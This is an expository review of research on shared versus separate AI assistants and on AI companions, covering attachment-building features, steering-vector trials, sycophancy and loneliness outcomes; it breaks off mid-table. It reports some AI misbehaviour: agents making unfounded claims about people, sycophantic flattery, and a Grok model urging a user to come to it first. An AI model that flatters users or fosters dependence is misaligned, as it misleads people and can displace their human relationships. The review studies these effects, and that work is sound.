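The single agent generally produced better results for the group than separate agents did. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible value from the computing budget, compared with 30% for separate agents. In the code queue, the figures were 92% and 81%. In the food orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication, and the single agent met it about twice as often.

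Poor timing explains much of the failure in the orders and bookings. Someone's agent nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in its context at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. Separate agents also made edits that went against the request in at least 65% of runs. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person.

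These were simulations without real users, and a single agent isn't always better. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's separate agents to insist on same-day appointments and to act on information from relatives, the agents' success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The researchers also reran order and booking cases that had failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of them with no changes, and in 73.1% when the researchers blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages.

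A shared assistant coordinates well partly because it sees everyone's requests together. It also has more influence, because it makes all the trade-offs itself. Separate assistants spread that influence, but each may argue for what its owner wants, and the friends would still need a way to agree before anyone pays a deposit.

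## Which features make people attached to an assistant?

The three friends can stop using their shared assistant once they have booked their weekend, but someone who talks to an assistant alone every evening may find it harder to stop. Attachment is a bond that a user feels with an assistant, and researchers measure it by signs such as sadness at parting, reliance and willingness to share personal things. Companion products combine many features that could produce this bond, so it is hard to tell from ordinary use which ones do.

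*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The products' features could explain this gap, but so could differences between their users, since people who want a companion are more likely to choose Replika.

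Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers. According to the theory, attached people try to stay close to someone, feel distress at separation, turn to that person for comfort, and feel more able to face the world because of them. These signs are distinct from enjoying someone's company, so a feature that creates attachment should make people sadder to part from the assistant, even if they don't enjoy the conversations any more than before.

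| Feature | Example | How it could create a bond |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "That sounds exhausting. I'm glad you told me." | People tend to like those who seem to like them |
| Simulated feeling | "I was worried about you." | The concern seems to be mutual |
| Claimed experience | "I was nervous in my first job too." | The assistant seems to have lived a similar life |
| Self-disclosure | "I don't usually admit this, but I hate being ignored." | People often answer one confidence with another |
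| Memory | "How was Tuesday's interview?" | Starting again with someone else would mean losing a shared history |
| Voice | A laugh or a softer tone | Sound conveys emotion that text leaves out |
| Constant availability | An instant reply at 3 a.m. | The assistant becomes the first place to turn when upset |
| Flattery | "You were right and your sister was wrong." | Agreement feels like being understood |

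### A trial that varied the dose

The idea of designing machines to build relationships with people is older than language models. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) summarises a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, which found that a computer agent's deliberate relationship-building behaviour affected how much people liked and trusted it and whether they wanted to keep interacting with it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative recent experiment. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, studied what it calls relationship-seeking behaviour, which combines the first four features in the table with humour, a distinct personality and signs of personal investment in the user.

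To control the amount, the researchers used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* (lambda) is its strength. If *h* had only two numbers, (2, 1), and *v* were (0.4, −0.2), a strength of 0.5 would change *h* to (2.2, 0.9), and a strength of −1 would change it to (1.6, 1.2). The real lists contain thousands of numbers.

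Kirk and colleagues found their vector using about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. A program adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The researchers applied *v* to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The model behaved as usual at *λ* = 0, was warmest and most personal at +1, and was cold and formal at −1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, and no less coherent.

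Written instructions can also make a model warm, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. People in the trial therefore received roughly the same level of warmth throughout.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths between −1 and +1, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to an assistant with or without memory of earlier conversations. People talked to their assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

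### What happened over four weeks

The table compares people who had a warm version (*λ* above zero) with people who had a cold one (*λ* below zero). All measures use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How likeable the assistant was | +7.4 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
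| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Warmth made the assistant more appealing mainly at the start. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people gradually found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at parting, however, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher values of *λ*.

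Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around *λ* = 0.5, and were lower at *λ* = +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model that displays excessive emotion or claims to have lived a human life may unsettle people, much as an almost human-looking robot can.

The cold versions were colder than the ordinary, unsteered model, so the 6.04-point difference in sadness doesn't show how much attachment a company would add by making a normal assistant warmer. The researchers used the cold versions for comparison because users could more easily change the unsteered model's behaviour.

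Most of these results also rely on self-reports. To add a behavioural measure, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them finish immediately or stay to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so staying took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent stayed, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). However, people with warm versions were not clearly more likely to stay than those with cold ones. Many people said goodbye even to the coldest version, and 15.8% of those who did felt worse about it afterwards.

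People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. The single session also had no clear effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, which suggests that repeated contact matters.

Participants were paid to talk to the assistant on a fixed timetable for a month, so they couldn't open it at midnight, talk for three hours or neglect a friend to use it. The trial is therefore good for comparing doses, but it doesn't show how much people would use a warm assistant if they were free to choose. It also tested only one model, which is much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

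### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction someone can seek a drug or a bet more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the assistant, and wanting by how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. They sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell during the month.

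| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Enjoyment fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23.0% of people who enjoyed the assistant less but were sadder to leave it. Warm versions made this pattern about four percentage points more common than cold versions did, or about one additional person in every 23. The difference was about nine points, or one in 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who debated politics with a cold one.

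People in a healthy relationship can also grow less excited by each other and much sadder at the thought of parting, as a couple might after ten years. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a healthy bond should bring other benefits as it deepens. In the trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the warm versions produced no discernible gain in psychosocial health.

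Still, the 23.0% can include people who did not become dependent. The sorting uses only the direction of each change, so the group includes anyone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. The average rise in sadness also came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant for good. Some may have been no more attached than before but had more reason to be sad. The timing matters less when comparing warm and cold versions, because everyone was about to lose the assistant.

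In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) calls the patterns addiction-like. The paper more cautiously describes its findings as early signals. It also notes that higher doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, whereas the warmest assistant put people off. A direct test of dependence would let people use an assistant freely, then measure whether they keep returning when they enjoy it less or have decided to cut down.

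### Feelings, experiences and confidences

The steering vector changed several behaviours at once, so the trial can't show whether "I was worried about you" creates more attachment than a kind reply that doesn't claim worry. The other evidence on simulated feeling comes mostly from users' own accounts. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), many people knew that their companion was artificial and still experienced its care as genuine. Telling users that the assistant has no feelings may therefore do little to weaken a bond, though the study didn't test this.

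Claims of real experience can also hurt people who are already attached. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by users of Character.AI. One user was distressed because the character kept claiming to be real, which made the user want that to be true while knowing it wasn't. About a fifth of the posts described emotional attachment, but people who post about a companion are probably more attached than those who don't. The posts also can't show what caused the attachment.

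*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on self-disclosure. They used an exercise that makes strangers feel close by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The 492 participants, all students, exchanged written answers with a partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google model that had generated six student characters.

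When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI characters than to the real students after discussing emotional topics. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and social life, which the researchers used to measure self-disclosure. This greater self-disclosure appeared to explain the difference in closeness. When participants believed their partner was an AI, they felt less close and wrote shorter answers, but still developed some closeness.

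Because the researchers had prepared every answer in advance, the partner couldn't have created closeness by remembering what a participant had said, sympathising with it or agreeing with it. But the researchers assigned people to a human or an AI partner, not to a particular amount of self-disclosure, so other differences in the writing may have contributed. The AI's characters also had invented lives, which made its personal disclosures claims of human experience. Closeness after 15 minutes is only an early step towards a bond that makes parting painful.

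According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), in earlier experiments that varied disclosure directly, people disclosed more about themselves to a chatbot that shared things about itself. They were also more satisfied and more willing to use it again. These benefits depend on the chatbot's disclosures being relevant and seeming appropriate. If someone describes a divorce and the assistant replies with a story about its favourite film, the story is unlikely to bring them closer.

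### Memory, voice and constant availability

Two large trials found little sign that memory makes people attached to an assistant. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had no clear effect on how likeable or engaging people found the assistant, and only a small effect (3.0 points) on whether they saw it as a friend. People did notice the memory. When asked whether the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without. Warmth could also make the assistant seem more personalised. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

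*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that focused mainly on memory. For five days, 992 people talked daily with an assistant about their relationships with other people. One group's assistant received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a survey they had filled in, and a third's had no information about them. Closeness to the assistant increased from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups. It averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with no personal information.

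The researchers conclude that repeated contact matters more than personalisation. Memory may still have encouraged people to reveal more. In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details in their messages grew faster with memory than without, although people didn't report sharing more. The trials lasted only five days and four weeks, so neither could test the effect of years of shared history. After three years, someone may stay with an assistant partly because no other product has a record of their illness, divorce and new job.

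Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of voice in a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive voice. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice, and 6.16 with the expressive voice. More time doesn't necessarily mean more attachment, and the two voice versions differed in more than sound because the expressive one also had different instructions about what to write.

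The first version of that paper, from March 2025, linked voice to slightly less emotional dependence. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) later reported that the trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more were more dependent. The trial is therefore poor evidence that voice either creates attachment or prevents it. It also leaves open whether heavy use causes dependence or results from it.

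According to attachment theory, people become attached to someone who reliably responds when they need comfort. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that AI companions are available around the clock at little or no cost. De Freitas argues that constant availability gives them an advantage over human partners, who have to sleep and work. Some assistants advertise this availability. In one test, a Grok model told a simulated user to "come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments".

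None of this isolates availability as a cause of attachment. Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trial had the same short slot each weekday, so availability can't explain why the warm versions produced more attachment. Some attachment evidently develops even with such limited access. To measure the effect of availability, researchers could give two groups the same assistant but let one group use it only at certain hours. Attachment theory predicts a weaker bond in that group, especially if its members can't use the assistant when they are upset.

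### Flattery

Sycophancy could create attachment by making people feel understood, and it also spares them arguments. If a user complains about his sister, a friend may ask what she said first, while a sycophantic assistant takes his side.

Experiments show that people find sycophancy attractive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people given a choice preferred a sycophantic assistant to more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because its advice was better.

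People can trust an assistant and want to use it again without being attached to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussion of ChatGPT and found that many users were irritated by its flattery. Some described depending emotionally on its approval, but only about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction.

Sycophancy also complicates the evidence on warmth. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model for sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9% at *λ* = −1.5 to 88.6% at *λ* = +1.5, a slightly wider range of *λ* than people experienced in the trial. People may therefore have become attached to the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them. Agreement probably can't explain all of the attachment, because sycophancy kept rising with *λ* while attachment peaked at moderate warmth. Testing an assistant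 that was kind but willing to disagree would help to separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

### How training could favour these traits

Companies often have raters compare replies, then train the assistant to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge a short exchange, which is when warmth has its greatest advantage. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions had an 11-point lead in engagement on first impressions, nearly three times their lead after a month. A model trained on those first impressions would become warmer than people's later opinions justify. The same training could increase flattery, since people rate sycophantic replies highly. A company could therefore build an assistant that encourages attachment without intending to.

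The trend before 2026 fits this explanation. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a *λ* of 0.27, about halfway between the ordinary Llama model and the strength that produced the most attachment. But this doesn't establish the cause, since companies may also have made their assistants friendlier on purpose. ChatGPT users can now adjust its warmth too.

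A 2026 test found large differences between companies. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four users, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, in 800 conversations with eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. In most conversations, the simulated user gradually treated the assistant more like a person, expressed affection for it, depended on it, or did all three. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 then each scored every assistant reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the bond).

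Averaged over all conversations, the two Claude models scored 0.14 and 0.26, the two GPT-5 models about 0.4, the two Gemini models about 0.8, and the two Grok models 0.82 and 0.99. The order is more reliable than the size of the gaps. The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 was. The judges ranked the models almost identically, so Claude's low scores don't simply reflect a Claude model judging its own family.

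Larger and smaller models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than a model's size. Singh and colleagues measured how models respond to attachment, not whether real users become attached. Their scores aren't comparable with Kirk and colleagues', and they also don't show whether the rise has continued. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast scored lower than its predecessor, and the test predates models such as GPT-6 Astra.

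## Does AI companionship make people better or worse off?

Attachment to an AI companion isn't harmful in itself, since people are attached to their friends and dogs and are often better off for it. Whether a companion makes someone better or worse off depends on how the rest of their life goes, which researchers mostly measure by loneliness, time spent with other people and general well-being.

In several studies, people who used AI companions heavily were lonelier than others. Lonely people may seek out companions, or companions may make people lonelier. Both may be true if, for example, someone turns to a companion out of loneliness and then sees less of their friends. Or a third factor, such as a break-up, may increase both loneliness and use.

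### How heavy users can be lonelier when the product does nothing

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the other 800 use an AI companion heavily. The companion has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 720 | 12% |

A survey of this town would show loneliness to be more than four times as common among heavy users, purely because of who chose to use the product. If the companion then helps 20 of the 100 lonely heavy users stop being lonely, the share of heavy users who are lonely falls to 80 out of 180, or 44%. That is still more than three times the share among everyone else, so the survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

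This problem is called confounding. A factor other than the product, in this case how lonely people were at the start, affects both use and the outcome. Researchers can compare people who started out equally lonely, but they can adjust only for what they measured. Following people over time helps to establish whether use or loneliness came first, but a break-up in March could still lead to more use in April and more loneliness in July. Random assignment addresses confounding by making the groups alike, on average, at the start.

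### Three trials lasting two to four weeks

In the largest of three recent trials, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. Li, Folk and colleagues (*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, 2026) compared an AI companion with a person.

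| Trial | People | Length | What the AI groups did | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Used ChatGPT for at least 5 minutes a day | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 3 weeks | Wrote to Replika for at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference |
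| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | Wrote to a supportive chatbot every day | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | Fell only among those texting a student |

#### Versions of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues compared text with two kinds of voice, and also varied whether conversations were open-ended, personal or non-personal. Participants sent and received more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

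The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. The earlier version, from March 2025, highlighted apparent early benefits of voice.

The revised paper reports that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the version and the type of conversation but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. People who were already lonely may have chosen to talk more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results also can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

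#### Replika and word games

Guingrich and Graziano's trial compared people who used Replika with people who played word games such as Wordle, which are also solitary and typed and reward people for coming back. After three weeks, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after the first and second weeks, but not after the third.

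The trial makes a large harm or benefit unlikely over three weeks of use at ten minutes a day, but it could have missed a smaller effect. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and psychologists would usually call 0.45 a medium-sized effect.

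Some participants felt that Replika had affected their lives. The more human qualities they attributed to it, the more they said it had helped their relationships with family and friends. People who had wanted company more at the start also tended to see it as more human. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that a companion affects people's social lives partly because they see it as human. But these participants' scores for social health were no better or worse than other people's. Players who attributed human qualities to the word games also tended to report larger effects on their social lives, so the pattern may partly reflect how some people fill in questionnaires.

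#### A chatbot and a fellow student

Li and colleagues recruited students in their first semester at university, when many are at risk of loneliness. The students chatted with Sam, a chatbot that listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them, texted another student, or wrote in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but two weeks later the Sam group was no less lonely than the journal group. Loneliness fell by about nine percent among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. These students were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

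Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to return the empathy when writing to a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot offers them no chance to give it.

De Freitas objects that the students paired with a peer had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A peer at the same university can also become a friend or introduce someone to other people. That is a real advantage of human contact, but it makes the comparison less relevant to someone who has nobody to text. The trial's researchers say that a companion might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, and that their results don't show that chatbots make anyone lonelier.

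### Short-term relief

A single conversation with an AI companion can make people feel less lonely. The main evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024). In its experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos or writing in a journal. The best explanation was that people felt heard. They also underestimated how much the conversation would help.

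In a week-long study, people reported less loneliness after each day's conversation with an AI companion than before it. Loneliness also fell over the week, but it fell in the control group too. The researchers suggest this may be because people experienced the study's daily check-ins as caring. De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable because it returned with each session but didn't build up across sessions.

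These results are compatible with the longer trials. The week-long study measured loneliness just before and just after a conversation, while Li and colleagues, like Guingrich and Graziano, used a broader questionnaire about companionship and closeness, with weeks between the first and last answers. A companion could make someone feel less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are in general.

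There is some evidence of longer-lasting benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which university students who received a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. Some of the improvement could have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better, which this comparison doesn't control for. Because the product was meant to improve well-being, the result also may not apply to companions designed to keep people talking. However, the warm assistants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial produced no discernible gain in psychosocial health.

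### Following people for a year

Most trials end before a companion could change someone's friendships. Longer studies can follow such changes, but they let people choose how much to use the product.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one of the four surveys, 979 completed all of them (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At any one time, 26% to 30% used chatbots for social purposes. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people probably didn't have an AI companion in the usual sense.

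The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

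The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore the better supported of the two. A single question is a noisy measure, although the broader scale may have been too stable to show a small change within a few months. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They asked about break-ups, house moves and other major events, but these didn't predict greater chatbot use. Such events are therefore less likely to explain the pattern, but a list of life events wouldn't capture depression that developed slowly.

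#### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. The researchers measured how far the product had become part of people's daily lives, how much they used it for companionship, and how much they told it about themselves. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

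People who used the product intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as displacement, meaning that time with the companion replaces time with people.

The associations are small. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time with others. One standard deviation less time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human contact:

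−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

On the individual well-being questions, that is a few hundredths of a point.

On the paper's estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for roughly 30% of the association between intensity and well-being, and about the same share for the other two measures of engagement. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that lower contact "mainly explained" the links with well-being. For intensity, the association through contact was −0.02, while a larger association of −0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for contact, though the latter wasn't statistically significant.

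The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, when they also measured current use and well-being. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped going out and started talking to Character.AI more. Engagement at the start, considered apart from later use, didn't significantly predict later well-being.

Another 63% of the original participants never completed the second survey, mostly because they had left the platform the researchers recruited from. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't remove differences they didn't measure. The study justifies further research on displacement, but it is weak evidence of how much displacement companions cause.

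### Who does well and who does badly

An average effect near zero could mean that companions do little to anyone, or that they help some people and harm others. Several studies have therefore looked for differences between users.

#### The reason for using it

An earlier study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated their chats. The main reason users gave for using the product was a poor guide to how they used it. Only 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

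Overall, people who used the chatbot more intensively had higher well-being, but those who used it for companionship had lower. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, and they told it more about themselves.

The researchers report that the negative link between companionship use and well-being was stronger among intensive users. Among other users, well-being was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users, the coefficients imply almost no difference (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so the stronger negative link does not mean that they felt worse the more they used the product. For self-disclosure, the same calculation does imply lower well-being among companionship users, by 0.30 for each standard deviation (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

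Both patterns depend on the 130 or so people who chose companionship as their main reason. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions, neither pattern was significant. Disclosure might also go with low well-being without causing it, because people in distress have more distress to disclose. In the donated chats, conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about distress.

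The publicity for the study claimed more than the paper did. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". A one-time survey can't show that opening up caused this, and according to the paper, people with lower well-being may be the ones who seek companionship.

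#### The size of someone's social circle

If AI companions made up for a lack of friends, the link between having few friends and feeling bad should be weaker among people who use AI for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the same survey. However, they did find a narrower gap in well-being between people with small and large social circles among intensive users in general.

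The researchers see this as a possible warning that heavy use weakens the benefits of having friends. The same coefficient means that the association between intensive use and higher well-being was strongest among people with small social circles. One standard deviation more intensity was associated with well-being 0.36 higher for someone whose circle was one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 higher for someone whose circle was one standard deviation above it. Heavy use may be displacing friendship or supporting people who have few friends, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

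Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much people used them didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were better predictors. Their seven types of user include the "Fulfilled Dependent", who depends on a companion and feels fulfilled, and the "Lonely Light", who uses one rarely and is lonely. A daily time limit would therefore miss some people who are struggling and restrict some who are not.

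#### The closeness of the bond

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI for social purposes into five groups by how they related to it. Three-quarters of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. The table lists the groups from the most distant relationship to the closest. Relatedness means a feeling of care and connection. Both scores are on seven-point scales.

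| Group | Share of users | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The people with the closest bonds were the least lonely, which is evidence against the idea that a close bond with an AI always leaves people isolated. They also found the AI the most useful, and on average they didn't firmly believe it could feel anything.

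But the groups explained 34% of the variation in relatedness and only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Part of that difference comes from the questions, because those on relatedness were about how interacting with the AI affected people's feelings of closeness, so people who felt close to their AI would naturally score highly. The loneliness questions covered life in general. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI may meet an immediate need for connection without resolving a wider lack of it.

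The closest group had only about 30 people, and the study doesn't show whether the bond reduced their loneliness or whether less lonely people form happier bonds. Participants had used their companion for an average of 19 months, so anyone it had made miserable had probably quit before the survey, which would make close bonds look better than they are.

Analyses of what users write also give mixed results. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found that users' online language focused more on other people, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 15 users described feeling validated and more socially confident, but also a risk of relying on the companion too much. People may write more about loneliness because they feel lonelier, or because a companion has made it easier to put into words.

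### The case for support and the case for displacement

De Freitas uses attachment theory to argue that a companion can be a safe haven, which comforts people when they are upset, and perhaps a secure base, which gives them the confidence to deal with the rest of life. The experiments on single conversations are good evidence for the safe haven. De Freitas admits that the evidence for the secure base is more tentative. It includes the six-week student study and a survey in which 18% of American teenagers said they had used companions to practise social interactions.

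Relief can also be worthwhile without being a cure, just as a painkiller is useful even if the headache returns tomorrow. For a widower awake at 3 a.m., the realistic alternative to an AI companion may be being alone, so a trial showing that contact with a fellow student works better doesn't count against the companion. The trials also found little sign of harm, and, as in the invented town, a product that helps lonely people could still have lonely users.

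Those who worry that AI companions displace friendships accept that companions bring relief, but see that relief as the source of the danger. Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack". It relieves the discomfort that might have led someone to phone a friend, but provides less of what a friendship would. Friends are sometimes busy, sometimes disagree and sometimes need help themselves, so someone used to a companion may come to find them hard work. As the friendships weaken, the companion becomes more attractive, which weakens the friendships further. In the survey of teenagers that De Freitas cites, a third had chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation.

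De Freitas also describes a less familiar way this could happen. People need to give care as well as receive it, and a companion that seems vulnerable may receive care that would otherwise have gone to another person. This differs from Li's suggestion that users can't give anything back to a chatbot, because users may well feel that they are giving something even though nobody benefits.

In their year-long study, Zhang and colleagues add that if AI companions displace human contact, people who never use one would also be affected. If Ben talks to his companion instead of phoning his brother, his brother loses a conversation too, and a survey of companion users would not record that loss.

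Both accounts could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. Short-term relief is currently better established than lasting displacement, because experiments have shown that conversations cause relief, while the evidence for displacement comes from people who chose how much to use AI companions. But the experiments are poorly suited to finding displacement, because they involved ten minutes of use a day, which few people would have to take from time with friends. People in Sahandi and Banks's sample averaged about five and a half hours a week, nearly five times as much.

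### Studies that could separate them

A waiting-list trial would come closest to settling the question, because the three explanations predict different results. Researchers would recruit people who already want a companion, give half of them access immediately and ask the rest to wait six months. They would measure loneliness and contact with other people before the trial and every few weeks after it starts, using questionnaires and, if possible, call records or location data.

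| Explanation | Loneliness with immediate access | Contact with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people choose companions, which have no effect | The same as on the waiting list | The same |
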